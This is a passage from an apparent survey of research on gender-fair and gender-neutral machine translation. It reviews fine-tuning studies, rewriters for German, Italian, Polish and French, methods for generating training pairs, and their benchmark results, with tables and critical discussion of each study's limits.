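| None | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| One person, pronoun | 82.3 | +27.4 | 66.3 | +29.7 |
| One person, pronoun and tag | 81.7 | +26.6 | 69.0 | +26.4 |
| One person, tag | 84.1 | +24.2 | 70.9 | +13.2 |
| Two people, tags | 77.4 | +1.1 | 80.6 | +0.3 |
| List of two people, tags | 80.6 | +2.0 | 83.1 | +8.7 |

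A tag directly after the right word did not stop the gender from spreading, but training examples with two people did, and this required no additional sentences.

However, the systems trained on two-person examples did no better than the original systems when the test sentences had no tags. When a program identified whom the pronoun referred to and added the tags automatically, the system trained on full two-person sentences reached 79.9% for German and 77.7% for Spanish.

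### Teaching a new neutral form

The same study includes an early attempt to teach neutral forms. German and Spanish had no widely accepted neutral forms, so Saunders and colleagues invented placeholders for a neutral article and noun ending, and for a neutral possessive in German. They added examples such as "The trainer finished their work" to the fine-tuning data and made the placeholders available for rescoring. They then tested the systems on WinoMT sentences with "they".

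| Fine-tuning examples | German, right person | German, other person | Spanish, right person | Spanish, other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | – | 4.2 | – |
| One person, pronoun | 13.5 | +28.8 | 6.4 | +3.9 |
| One person, pronoun and tag | 27.3 | +28.2 | 25.4 | +25.1 |
| One person, tag | 23.0 | +39.6 | 32.1 | +27.5 |
| Two people, tags | 20.2 | +18.7 | 38.8 | +10.0 |
| List of two people, tags | 19.4 | +4.4 | 56.5 | +0.7 |

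The best result for the placeholders was 56.5%, compared with 83.1% for masculine and feminine forms with the same kind of examples. The original corpora contained feminine nouns but none of the placeholders. The test also used professions that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the systems had to add the placeholder endings to words they had never seen with them.

The pronoun alone helped little in Spanish because "su" can mean "his", "her" or "their". In German, the invented possessive gave the system another sign that the person was neutral.

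The neutral form also spread to the other person, especially after training on tagged sentences about one person. That isn't necessarily a mistake in this test, because the source doesn't state the other person's gender. But the same system could also use a neutral form for the woman in "She thanked the pensioners". Gemma and Qwen made this kind of error in the Glitter test without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on a small set of only neutral examples could make the problem worse.

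### One neutral pronoun in English

A neutral form should be easier to teach if it is already an ordinary word. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) studied translation into English from languages without gendered pronouns. The Turkish sentences "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" mean that Sally and Adam are rivals and that one of them runs faster. GPT-4 and Google Translate both translated the second sentence as "He runs faster", but the dataset's correct answer is "One runs faster".

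In other sentences, the context identifies the person. For example, if an uncle is an astronaut and an aunt is a chef, the one who prepares meals in zero gravity is the uncle, so the translation needs "he".

The dataset is only partly hand-made. GPT-4 wrote 3,436 of the 3,950 English sentences, and people checked and edited them. Four annotators wrote the other 514. The annotators also corrected machine translations of the sentences into the source languages.

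Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART-50, a multilingual neural translation model from 2020, on 1,810 examples, which they expanded to 5,430 by changing the punctuation, the sentence structure and the order in which people appeared. All the training examples used personal names, while most of the test sentences used titles such as "duke" and "duchess" or roles such as "uncle" and "aunt". The test also included Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct pronouns, averaged over six languages.

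| Test sentences | mBART-50 before fine-tuning | mBART-50 after fine-tuning | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context identifies the person | 42 | 79 | 88 |
| Person unknown, stereotype possible | 1 | 93 | 3 |
| Person unknown, no stereotype | 0 | 92 | 2 |
| All | 17 | 88 | 35 |

The fine-tuned model was right in 83% of the sentences with titles and roles and 94% of those written by the annotators. Its accuracy was 90% for Estonian and 82% for Azerbaijani. A version fine-tuned only on Indonesian still averaged 78% across all six languages.

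The comparison with a June 2023 version of GPT-4 makes the gain look larger than it is. The test accepted only "one" as neutral, because Zahraei and Emami thought "they" could refer to either one person or both. In the full dataset, GPT-4 used "they" in about 13% of the sentences where the person was unknown. Counting those as correct would raise its score to only about 15% to 16%, so most of its answers did add a gender.

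The task was also unusually uniform. The examples name a man and a woman and then use a pronoun for one of them, and only one neutral word is correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about German or Italian, where a neutral translation can be worded in many ways.

General translation also got worse. On OPUS-100, a collection of varied sentences, BLEU fell from 0.15 to 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1. COMET, a quality score produced by a neural network trained on human judgments, fell by 0.14 to 0.21 across all six languages. For Turkish, for example, it went from 0.07 to −0.11. Zahraei and Emami call the overall decrease slight, but it came from training to correct one pronoun in one type of sentence.

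### Rewriting Italian with the schwa

A rewriter changes the text after translation, so training it can't damage the translation system. In *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) trained models to replace masculine and feminine Italian endings with the schwa. They took gendered translations of ambiguous English sentences from MT-GenEval and mGeNTE. One of the researchers wrote a schwa version of each under a linguist's supervision, producing 2,278 pairs. In one pair, "I cittadini devono essere tutelati" (citizens must be protected) becomes "ə cittadinə devono essere tutelatə".

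They fine-tuned small models on these pairs and used Neo-GATE to compare them with larger chat models that received only instructions and examples in the prompt. The main score is the percentage of annotated words for people that appear in the output with the correct schwa form. The misgeneration score measures how often a model uses such forms in the wrong places, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Correct forms | Misgeneration |
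|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT5 | 220 million | Fine-tuning | 67.0 | 16.1 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 17.4 |
| mT0 | 580 million | Fine-tuning | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Ministral | 8 billion | Prompt with 32 examples | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Prompt with 16 examples | 23.6 | 28.3 |

IT5, trained specifically on Italian, was by far the smallest model and did best. In this case, fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples worked better than giving a larger model a few examples in its prompt. Both chat models date from 2024, and a stronger one might need fewer examples. The fine-tuned models also differed widely in their results, which shows that the same data can affect one model much more than another.

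The models often changed only part of a phrase, as in "Lə miə amicə tedesca è andatə" (my German friend went), where "tedesca" (German) stays feminine. They also added the schwa where it wasn't needed. "Atleta" (athlete) can refer to a man or a woman, but one output had "L'atletə colombianə".

The training pairs teach a model how to change gendered forms but not when to. The sentences from MT-GenEval came from the part of the corpus where an earlier sentence reveals the person's gender, but the rewriter was trained without that earlier sentence. For example, in "Ciò la portò a intraprendere una carriera parallela come scrittrice" (that led her to a parallel career as a writer), "la" and "scrittrice" become "lə" and "scrittorə". A rewriter that receives only Italian can't check whether the English text was about a woman. Mainardi and colleagues also warn that each training sentence uses a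 single gender for everyone it mentions, so the method may fail on more complex texts.

### Inclusive Polish

Wróblewska and Żuk fine-tuned LLMs on human-written examples to rewrite Polish in gender-inclusive form and to translate between English and gender-inclusive Polish. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The researchers had 23,532 training examples for rewriting, about ten times as many as Mainardi and colleagues. The texts included laws, news, stories and transcripts. They scored the words each model changed with F1, which combines the share of its changes that were right with the share of the necessary changes it made. Fine-tuning raised the score of the best model, the Polish LLM Bielik-11B, from 0.5 to 68.7 out of 100. Examples in the prompt raised the original model's score only to 1.9, and detailed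 guidelines only to 3.1. The scores before fine-tuning were low partly because the models rewrote much more than the gendered words, and every unnecessary new word counts as an error.

After fine-tuning, Bielik did better without the guidelines than with them. Of the changes it made, 73% were right, but it made only 65% of the necessary ones. Its accuracy on a general Polish knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

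Translation into Polish was less successful. The human-written translation set had only 1,728 training pairs, all from European legal acts. The researchers also made a larger set by pairing the inclusive Polish texts from the rewriting task with machine-translated English. The table shows Bielik's BLEU scores on the human-written test set.

| Training | Polish to English | English to Polish |
|---|---|---|
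| No fine-tuning | 47.6 | 41.5 |
| 1,728 human-written pairs | 55.2 | 34.3 |
| About 23,500 pairs with machine-translated English | 57.3 | 34.3 |

Fine-tuning improved translation into English, where the model mostly had to turn pairs such as "szli i szły" into one English word. For translation into Polish, both training sets lowered BLEU. They also lowered chrF, a measure of matching character sequences, from the original model's 71.8 to 55.1 with the smaller set and 63.9 with the larger. These figures don't support Wróblewska and Żuk's conclusion that the tuning leaves overall translation quality intact.

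The paper attributes the small set's weak results to its size and lack of variety. The larger set had both more examples and more kinds of text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

BLEU is also a poor measure of inclusive language. A person rated Bielik's Polish translations of 114 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The translations with the lowest BLEU scores averaged 1.3 for completeness but 3.6 for gender inclusivity. A model can use inclusive forms in a translation that leaves out much of the source.

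### Forgetting gender instructions

LLM users can request a particular gender in the prompt, but fine-tuning on ordinary parallel data can weaken the model's ability to follow that request. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million English–Spanish translation examples, half in each direction. Translation quality rose slightly, from 86.0 to 87.0 on a roughly 100-point version of COMET.

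They then tested whether the model still followed gender instructions. They took 300 sentences per requested gender from MT-GenEval and told the model to give the person the opposite gender from the source, even if this contradicted the pronouns. A low score therefore means the model ignored the instruction, not that it mistranslated the source.

Scholz and colleagues compared several ways to prevent forgetting. One was EWC. Another was to mix in 800 examples of the gender task, split equally among Spanish, German and Arabic, and 800 general instructions. They also ran this experiment with the gender instruction worded differently in the training examples. The table shows the percentage of translations that had the requested gender.

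| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.0 |
| Translations only | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Translations with EWC | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Translations and 800 gender examples, same wording as the test | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| Translations and 800 gender examples, different wording | 17.5 | 7.0 |

Matching examples more than restored the ability, but only when the training instruction had the same wording as the test instruction. The test prompt said that the person referred to "should be" male or female. When the training instruction differed slightly, asking for a translation that "represents the subject as" male or female, the gender examples had no benefit in the test.

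The result was less clear-cut when the researchers fine-tuned the model on English–Arabic translations. The Arabic score fell from 61.0% to 24.0%, and gender examples with the same wording raised it to 73.8%. In a run with differently worded gender and formality examples, the Arabic score was only 20.2%. But German reached 37.3% in that run, compared with 8.5% after fine-tuning on translations alone, so some of the training carried over to the new wording.

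Mixing in examples of formal and informal translation did not preserve the model's ability to follow gender instructions, and mixing in gender examples did not preserve its control of formality. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept the model's average score on general tests, such as maths and coding, at 65.1, compared with 66.8 before fine-tuning and 55.8 after fine-tuning without EWC, but it did not help with gender. Scholz and colleagues suggest that ordinary translation training keeps changing the same weights that the model needs to follow instructions about translation, but they did not measure this.

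Scholz and colleagues' experiments cover only masculine and feminine forms and leave open the effect on neutral translation. If requests for neutral wording are equally fragile, a developer who adds ordinary parallel data to an LLM could make it less gender-fair. Adding gender-fair pairs with a single fixed instruction might then help only users who phrase their request that way. Examples with many different instructions might work better, but the experiments did not test this.

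### What small sets can teach

A few hundred sentences can change how often a system uses forms it already knows, even for professions that are not in the training set. They are much less effective at teaching new forms. IT5 learned the schwa better than the earlier systems learned the invented endings, but it was trained on thousands of natural sentences rather than hundreds built from templates. The comparison is only suggestive, because IT5 was also a different kind of model and did not have to translate.

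Whether training carries over to new sentence types depends on the distinctions in the examples. mBART-50 could replace "Sally and Adam" with "the duke and duchess" because the rest of the pattern stayed the same. Systems trained on sentences about one person failed to distinguish between two people, but a few hundred examples with two people corrected this. For such errors, better-chosen examples can help more than additional ones. It is harder to make a small set varied when the output is free text, as the Polish translations from legal acts suggest.

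None of these experiments directly tests the claim that a lack of parallel data is the main obstacle to neutral translation. A direct test would fine-tune a translation system on ambiguous English sources with freely worded neutral translations, along with gendered sources whose gender the translation should keep. It would also vary the number of translation pairs without changing the kinds of text. The Polish study comes closest, but it mixes neutral wording with paired forms and changes the size and variety of its data together.

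## Training experiments with automatically generated pairs

Several teams have tried to end the shortage of training pairs by generating them with programs, which can produce millions. Most of these teams trained rewriters, which work within one language, and a few trained translation systems.

### Rules that turn gendered text into gender-fair text

The first generated pairs were in English. In 2021, two teams wrote rules that replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and "policeman" with "police officer" in ordinary sentences. They then trained models with the original sentences as input and the changed sentences as output. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, point out that the rules must also change some verbs, because "she knows" has to become "they know", and that "her" becomes "their" in some sentences and "them" in others. Both problems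 are manageable in English, and the trained models got fewer than 1% of words wrong on several test sets.

Languages with grammatical gender need many more rules for generating pairs. A program also has to determine whether a noun refers to a person. For example, German "Leiter" can mean "leader" or "ladder". A Spanish model trained on pairs generated by rules did not distinguish people from objects.

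For French, *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) avoids part of this problem with a dictionary of 315 collective nouns. Its rules replace "soldats" (soldiers) with "armée" (army), then change the article, verb and adjectives to agree with the new noun. The researchers generated 60,000 training pairs from Wikipedia and 60,000 from Europarl, and trained two small models on them. They also gave the task to Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from early 2024, with and without the matching dictionary entry.

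The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to match a human-written reference, as a percentage of the reference's length.

| System | Wikipedia | Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Rules | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| T5-small, trained on the rules' output | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| M2M100, trained on the rules' output | 6.6 | 4.2 |
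| Claude 3 Opus with the dictionary entry | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus without it | 13.9 | 10.7 |

Neither model did better than the rules that produced its training data. M2M100 corrected some of the rules' mistakes, such as a plural verb after a singular collective noun, but the models added others. T5-small wrote "main-d'uvre" for "main-d'œuvre" (labour) because it couldn't produce the letter "œ".

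Claude scored poorly without the dictionary partly because the test's references use collective nouns, so a different neutral wording counts as an error. Claude also made real mistakes, such as changing a debt owed "aux marchands" (to the merchants) into one owed "au négoce" (to trade). Collective nouns also can't replace a noun for one person.

INCLURE, an earlier French system by Lerner and Grouin (2024), keeps the noun and shows its feminine ending, merging "danseurs" and "danseuses" (male and female dancers) into "danseur·euses".

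### Starting from gender-fair text

Amrhein and colleagues reversed the direction by searching a large web corpus for sentences that people had written in gender-fair language and generating a gendered version of each. For English, they ran the rules backwards, so "they" became "he" or "she". On three test sets, a rewriter trained on the resulting pairs had word error rates of 0.04% to 0.40%, slightly lower than the 0.05% to 0.46% of a model they trained on pairs made with the forward rules.

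For German, they created the gendered half of each pair with machine translation instead of rules. Translating gender-fair text into English usually removes the gender star, and translating it back into German requires choosing a form again. In a sample of 100 sentences, gender-fair forms came back as generic masculines about 90% of the time.

The table follows the first clause of one sentence, "because every encounter with a student is different", through the procedure.

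| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Gender-fair original | Denn jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in ist anders |
| Translation into English | Because every encounter with a student is different |
| Translation back into German | weil jede Begegnung mit einem Schüler anders ist |
| Merged version | Denn jede Begegnung mit einem Schüler ist anders |

The round trip produced the masculine "einem Schüler", but it also replaced "denn" with "weil" (both mean "because"), moved the verb, and slightly changed the meaning of the rest of the sentence. A model trained on this pair would learn to make those unrelated changes too.

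The merging step prevents this by replacing only the gender-fair words in the original. For each one, a program finds the most similar word in the round-trip translation. It measures similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both words. "Schüler\*in" has ten characters and "Schüler" has seven, all of which match, so the similarity is 14/17, or 0.82. The program accepts matches above 0.6. If it can't match every gender-fair word, it uses the whole round-trip translation.

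The finished pair has the merged sentence as its source and the original as its target. In the formulas below, S is real gendered text, T is real gender-fair text, and a prime marks a version written by a program. The forward method trains a model to write T′ from S by maximising p(T′ | S), while the reverse method trains a model to write T from S′ by maximising p(T | S′).

A natural target side therefore matters because the model learns to reproduce errors in it. If a forward rule rewrote "Leiter" as "Leiter\*in" where it means "ladder", the model would learn to do the same. This error can't occur in the reverse direction, because a person who writes "Leiter\*in" means a leader. Merging can put a noun in the wrong grammatical case, but that error appears only in the input, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

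This method produced 8.8 million German pairs, so gender-fair German seems less scarce on the web than the tiny parallel corpora suggest. However, the search covered paired forms such as "Studentinnen und Studenten" and forms with a slash or a capital I ("StudentInnen"), none of which include non-binary people. The programs found all these forms by their spelling, so they missed neutral wording. Amrhein and colleagues believe their method could extend to neutral wording, but someone would first need a way to find it.

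Plural forms were much more common than singular ones in the web text. To get more singular forms, the researchers prompted a German language model with openings such as "Ein\*e Leiter\*in". They also fine-tuned the English–German translation model to produce more feminine forms, because a rewriter trained only on masculine input might not change feminine input. To do this, they took parallel sentences containing "Schülerinnen und Schüler", split each into a feminine and a masculine version, and added a matching label to the English side.

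The rewriter was tested on 1,200 German news sentences from the 1990s and compared with an earlier rule-based system. The table shows word error rates.

| System | All | Masculine input | Feminine input | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.6 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 24.1 |
| Rule-based system | 15.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| Round trip only | 18.0 | 16.1 | 19.8 | 11.0 | 23.2 |
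| Round trip with merging | 16.4 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Merging, more singular forms and more feminine input | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 19.7 |

The full method did best overall, but half of the test sentences had feminine forms, which the rule-based system did not handle. Masculine forms are much more common in real news, and the rule-based system made far fewer errors on them. The rewriter did best with plurals, where articles and adjectives are the same for all genders. Singular forms remained difficult despite several million additional training pairs.

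Volunteers still rated the rewriter's imperfect output as more gender-fair than the original text. Amrhein and colleagues recruited 294 people through groups that oppose gender discrimination and asked them to rate how gender-fair six German paragraphs were, on a scale of 1 to 5. The original paragraphs averaged 1.79, the rewriter's versions 2.93 and human rewrites 3.98. The volunteers had a particular interest in the subject, so their ratings do not represent German speakers in general.

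### Gender-swapped translation pairs

A counterfactual pair is a copy of an existing sentence pair with the person's gender changed in both languages. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) used such pairs at Microsoft to fine-tune translation systems from English into Spanish, French and Italian.

Naik and colleagues selected short sentences from the systems' training data that contained one profession and one gendered pronoun. A program swapped the pronoun in the English sentence. In the translation, it swapped the profession noun and used a statistical model to find the words that had to agree with it. For example, "Le soldat allemand est très content" (the German soldier is very happy) became "La soldate allemande est très contente". They kept both versions of each pair, so every profession appeared equally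 often in the masculine and the feminine.

They had first tried machine-translating the swapped English sentences, but this gave worse results, which they attribute to the translation systems' own gender bias. Amrhein and colleagues could use a biased translator because its output was the source text, but here the biased translations were the target text that the system was trained to produce.

The final sets were small, with 413 pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. Naik and colleagues compared them with the 388 hand-made sentences about professions from Saunders and Byrne. The table shows the percentage of people in WinoMT whose gender was translated correctly.

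| Fine-tuning data | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
| Hand-made sentences | 76.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| Gender-swapped pairs | 77.2 | 70.6 | 57.3 |
| Gender-swapped pairs and random training sentences | 77.2 | 73.4 | 58.0 |
| All three | 78.8 | 75.1 | 60.2 |

The paper reports gains of 19 to 23 percentage points with all three kinds of data together. Gender-swapped pairs alone added 16 to 21 points, about as much as the simple hand-made sentences did for Spanish and Italian, but less than they did for French. The main advantage of the swapped pairs was that they did little damage to general translation, lowering BLEU by at most 0.3 points, compared with up to 1.2 points for the hand-made sentences. But adding random training sentences to the hand-made set recovered most of that loss.

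The French system learned a new error from faulty pairs, often translating "she" as "il" (he). In one pair, the program changed "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing" to "she pays nothing". The French version had the feminine "la cliente" but still had "il ne paie rien" (he pays nothing). Other faulty pairs mentioned two people, and the program changed the gender of one person in English and the other in French. The sampled sentences contained "he" about three times as often as "she", so these mistakes mostly linked "she" to "il" rather than "he" to "elle".

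WinoMT didn't penalise this error because it checks only the noun for the person. It counted "la conductrice" (the female driver) as correct even when the next clause used "il" (he) for the same person. As with the hand-made sentences, the translations also often used feminine forms for the other person in the sentence. Spanish and Italian didn't have a similar pronoun error, probably because they usually leave out subject pronouns.

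The method covers only masculine and feminine forms and does not address sources that leave gender unstated.

### Translations that contain both forms

At Apple, Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, turned to ambiguous sources. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations if each person can be masculine or feminine. Their system writes one translation that contains both forms at each relevant point:

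(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each pair of forms to a person in the English sentence. If the user chooses a female secretary, the translation uses both "la secretaria" and "enojada", while the boss can still be either gender.

Few existing translations have this structure, so Garg and colleagues built a program that adds it to ordinary parallel data in four steps:

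- A language model marks the people in the English sentence whose gender is ambiguous.
- A fine-tuned translation model makes an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of the existing translation. It can change only word forms that depend on gender, so the rest of the human translation stays the same.
- The program combines the two versions, putting the words that differ side by side.
- Another model links each pair of forms to the person it describes.

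The researchers then trained three kinds of translation system. One used ordinary parallel data, and another used the same data plus about 50,000 structured examples per language pair. For the third, they ran the whole training corpus through the program. To measure bias, they compared the BLEU scores of the masculine and feminine versions of each system's output. A difference of zero would mean the two versions match their references equally well.

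| Target language | Ordinary data | With structured examples | Whole corpus converted | Change in general BLEU after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 10.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| French | 8.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Portuguese | 12.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Russian | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Italian | 11.6 | – | 3.2 | −0.3 |

Converting the whole corpus also made the systems more accurate about when to offer alternatives. For German, 87% of the sentences given alternatives needed them, up from 74% with the smaller set. The forms offered didn't consistently improve. Across the six languages, only 38% to 62% of the paired forms matched those in the reference, although a different but correct noun probably also counts as a mismatch.

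The frequency account may explain why conversion worked so well. Garg and colleagues changed the existing translations instead of adding new pairs beside them, so masculine-only translations of ambiguous sources largely disappeared from the training data. They also used the same format throughout, which kept the model from splitting probability among several wordings.

Garg and colleagues leave neutral forms to future work and suggest that their program could handle them if someone supplied the neutral terms. That might work for German "Lehrkraft" (teacher), but not where a neutral version needs a different sentence structure.

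### Generated pairs for neutral Italian

An LLM can restructure sentences more freely than a set of rules can. In their 2025 study of Italian rewriting, Piergentili and colleagues used 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences. An earlier project had generated these pairs by prompting an LLM in several steps to write sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral expressions from a dictionary.

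The earlier project had made the sentences to train a classifier, which labels a sentence as gendered or neutral. A classifier reads each sentence separately, so it didn't matter if the two sentences in a pair also differed in content. But a rewriter trained on such pairs learns to change the meaning.

To find these pairs, the researchers used BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their words. A score of 1 means the sentences are identical. They kept the 81,389 pairs that scored at or above the median of 0.944, which raised the average score from 0.904 to 0.970.

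The experiments used six open LLMs with 8 to 14 billion parameters: LLaMAntino, Velvet, Llama 3.1, Phi 4 and two sizes of Qwen3. Each was fine-tuned separately on the full and filtered sets. For the test, the models rewrote the 750 gendered Italian translations of ambiguous source sentences in mGeNTE. GPT-4o judged whether each rewritten sentence was gender-neutral, and BERTScore measured how much of the meaning remained.

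For comparison, the researchers also prompted LLMs that had no training for this task, giving each model eight examples and four versions of the instructions. The table also includes Inclusively, an existing model for Italian neutral rewriting that does not use prompts.

| Model | Neutral sentences, average | Neutral sentences, best prompt | BERTScore × 100, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.1% | 94.8 |
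| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4% | 57.2% | 89.2 |
| Phi 4 14B | 48.0% | 50.3% | 91.2 |
| LLaMAntino 8B | 38.1% | 46.5% | 89.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 25.6% | 97.0 |
| Inclusively | 38.8% | – | 96.4 |

A high BERTScore can reflect too little rewriting. Qwen3 4B, for example, scored 97.0 because it left most sentences nearly unchanged. Based on the scores of professional translators' neutral versions, Piergentili and colleagues treated any score above 87.9 as comparable with human rewriting.

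After fine-tuning on the full set, every model produced more neutral text than Inclusively. Four of the six also beat the best result of Llama 3.3 70B, a model five to nine times their size. But their BERTScores fell considerably, and the models added unrelated content when neutralizing sentences. Before fine-tuning, they usually failed by leaving gendered words unchanged.

Training on the filtered set kept BERTScore within the human range, but neutrality improved much less. Phi 4 and LLaMAntino produced fewer neutral sentences after this training than with prompts alone. Piergentili and colleagues conclude that selecting the most similar pairs taught the models to preserve the input too closely. They also found signs that the models had learned features that BERTScore rewards, which is a problem with using the same score to filter the data and judge the result.

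Training on the filtered set preserved more meaning but gave less neutrality than training on the full set. The experiment can't show how much of the lost neutrality came from having fewer pairs, because the filtered set also differed in content and the researchers did not train on a random half of the full set for comparison.

The content is a likely cause, given the filter's threshold. Professional translators' neutral versions had an average BERTScore of 0.933 against the gendered originals, below the filter's cutoff of 0.944, so an average professional rewrite would have failed. Because the filter measures similarity, which is only one part of quality, sentences with one changed word pass easily, while it is more likely to remove sentences that needed restructuring, even if their meaning is intact.

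Merging in the German study repaired pairs instead of discarding them, and it reduced the word error rate from 18.0% to 16.4% without removing difficult examples. The repair was possible because a program can replace "Schüler\*in" with "Schüler" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Neutral wording in Italian often changes the whole sentence, so a program would need to recognise which differences come from the neutral wording and which change the meaning.

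GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, outperformed every other prompted model without being trained on these pairs. It did best with a one-sentence English instruction and the eight examples. With longer instructions and a list of strategies, it reached only 74% to 75%. A developer could use such a model to write better training pairs for smaller models, or use it directly as the rewriter. Either way, the developer would be limited by access to a capable model rather than by the supply of existing gender-fair translations.

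### Rewriting the output or retraining the translator

A rewriter needs pairs in only one language, and the German experiment shows that these can come from ordinary web text. The rewriter can correct the output of any translation system, including a commercial one that outsiders can't retrain, as well as text that isn't a translation. In his thesis, *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, Piergentili (2026) describes working with an Italian e-learning company to add gender-neutral rewriting to the way it produces course material. Based on interviews there, he recommends that users keep control of the changes and that the tool fit into their existing writing software.

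Researchers are developing a similar tool for Greek. In *Gender Bias in English-to-Greek Machine Translation*, Gkovedarou, Daems and De Bruyne (2025) found gender bias in Google Translate and DeepL. GPT-4o usually gave suitable gendered and neutral alternatives when prompted for them. The same researchers presented ReGender, a gender-fair rewriter for English–Greek machine translation, as a poster at the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). The workshop's proceedings contain no paper on ReGender and no details of its training data or results.

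A rewriter's main weakness is that its input is usually only the translation. "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished their shift" can both become "L'infermiera ha finito il suo turno" in Italian, because "suo" doesn't show the owner's gender. The feminine "infermiera" is correct when the English has "her" but unjustified when it has "their". With the same Italian input in both cases, the rewriter must either keep the feminine or remove it, and it will be wrong in one of them.

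The usual tests don't penalise a model for neutralising too much. Piergentili and colleagues tested only sentences that needed neutral wording, so a model that neutralised everything would have had a perfect neutrality score. Amrhein and colleagues deliberately counted gender-fair forms as correct even for specific people. They argue that a rewriter can't rely on the gender in a machine translation because it may be a mistake. Their choice is reasonable when the source text is unavailable, but rewriting this way also removes genders that the source stated correctly. The Italian schwa rewriter of Mainardi and colleagues likewise replaced feminine words that referred to a woman.

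A rewriter could avoid this by reading the source as well. Měchura's tool Fairslator, described in *The past and future of Fairslator* (2026), takes a source sentence and its translation, looks for ambiguities, asks the user to resolve them, and rewrites the translation to match the answer. The current version covers translation from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and the University of Vienna is supporting a new open-source version.

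Training a neural rewriter to use the source would require triples of a source sentence, a gendered translation and the correct final version. This brings back the need for parallel data, although a program could build many triples from existing corpora. For example, it could use Garg and colleagues' detector of people whose gender is ambiguous to select which translations to change.

A retrained translation model works directly from the source text and needs no second model, but its developer has to generate pairs in two languages and avoid harming general translation. Garg and colleagues did this for masculine and feminine alternatives. Zahraei and Emami trained a translation model to produce neutral forms, using data written largely by GPT-4, but the target was the English pronoun "one". No study from 2026 seems to train a translation model on generated gender-fair pairs for a language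 with grammatical gender. The 2026 workshop's programme includes the Greek rewriter but no such model.

The German round trip could supply data for this experiment because its intermediate step pairs the gender-fair clause about "einem\*r Schüler\*in" with the English "every encounter with a student". Amrhein and colleagues used the English only to produce gendered German, but the same procedure could create millions of English–German pairs with natural gender-fair targets. Wróblewska and Żuk built their larger Polish set in a similar way, but that set did not improve translation into Polish.

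A German translator trained this way would also need many English sources that specify gender, since nearly all the generated English would be ambiguous. To keep the translator from learning the masculine default from the existing corpus, its developer would have to change or label the masculine translations of ambiguous sources. If users later preferred "-ens" to the gender star, the developer would have to retrain the whole translator, whereas a developer with a separate rewriter could replace only the rewriter.

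## Studies of what happens inside the models

A system that correctly translates "librarian" as the feminine "la bibliotecaria" in a sentence with "she" may have used the pronoun, or it may write "librarian" in the feminine whatever the pronoun is. Training data that teaches a system to use pronouns may not stop it from guessing a gender when the source doesn't specify one. To test whether a system uses the pronoun or guesses, researchers have changed single words in the source, traced which parts of a prompt affect the output, and switched off parts of the network.

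### Sentences that differ in one pronoun

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, rearranged WinoMT into minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in a pronoun. One pair is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". Minimal Pair Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which both translations have the right gender, here "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario". A system that always writes "la bibliotecaria" gets half of these sentences right but none of the pairs.

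OPUS-MT gave 42.6% of the people in WinoMT the right gender in Italian but got only 6.1% of the pairs right. The figures were 57.0% and 30.2% for NLLB, and 60.9% and 38.5% for mBART-50. Most of the correct pairs involved jobs held by more women than men. None of the three systems wrote "la meccanica" for a mechanic who is "she" in the source.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, by the same group, adds a third version of each sentence that has no gender cue, using clauses such as "because they know a lot about books". Prior Bias is the split between masculine and feminine translations of these sentences. If a system uses masculine forms such as "il bibliotecario" in 85 of 100 cases and feminine forms in the other 15, its Prior Bias is 85% masculine.

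The measure ignores translations in which the program detects no gender, so neutral wording earns no credit.

### Translation training and the masculine preference

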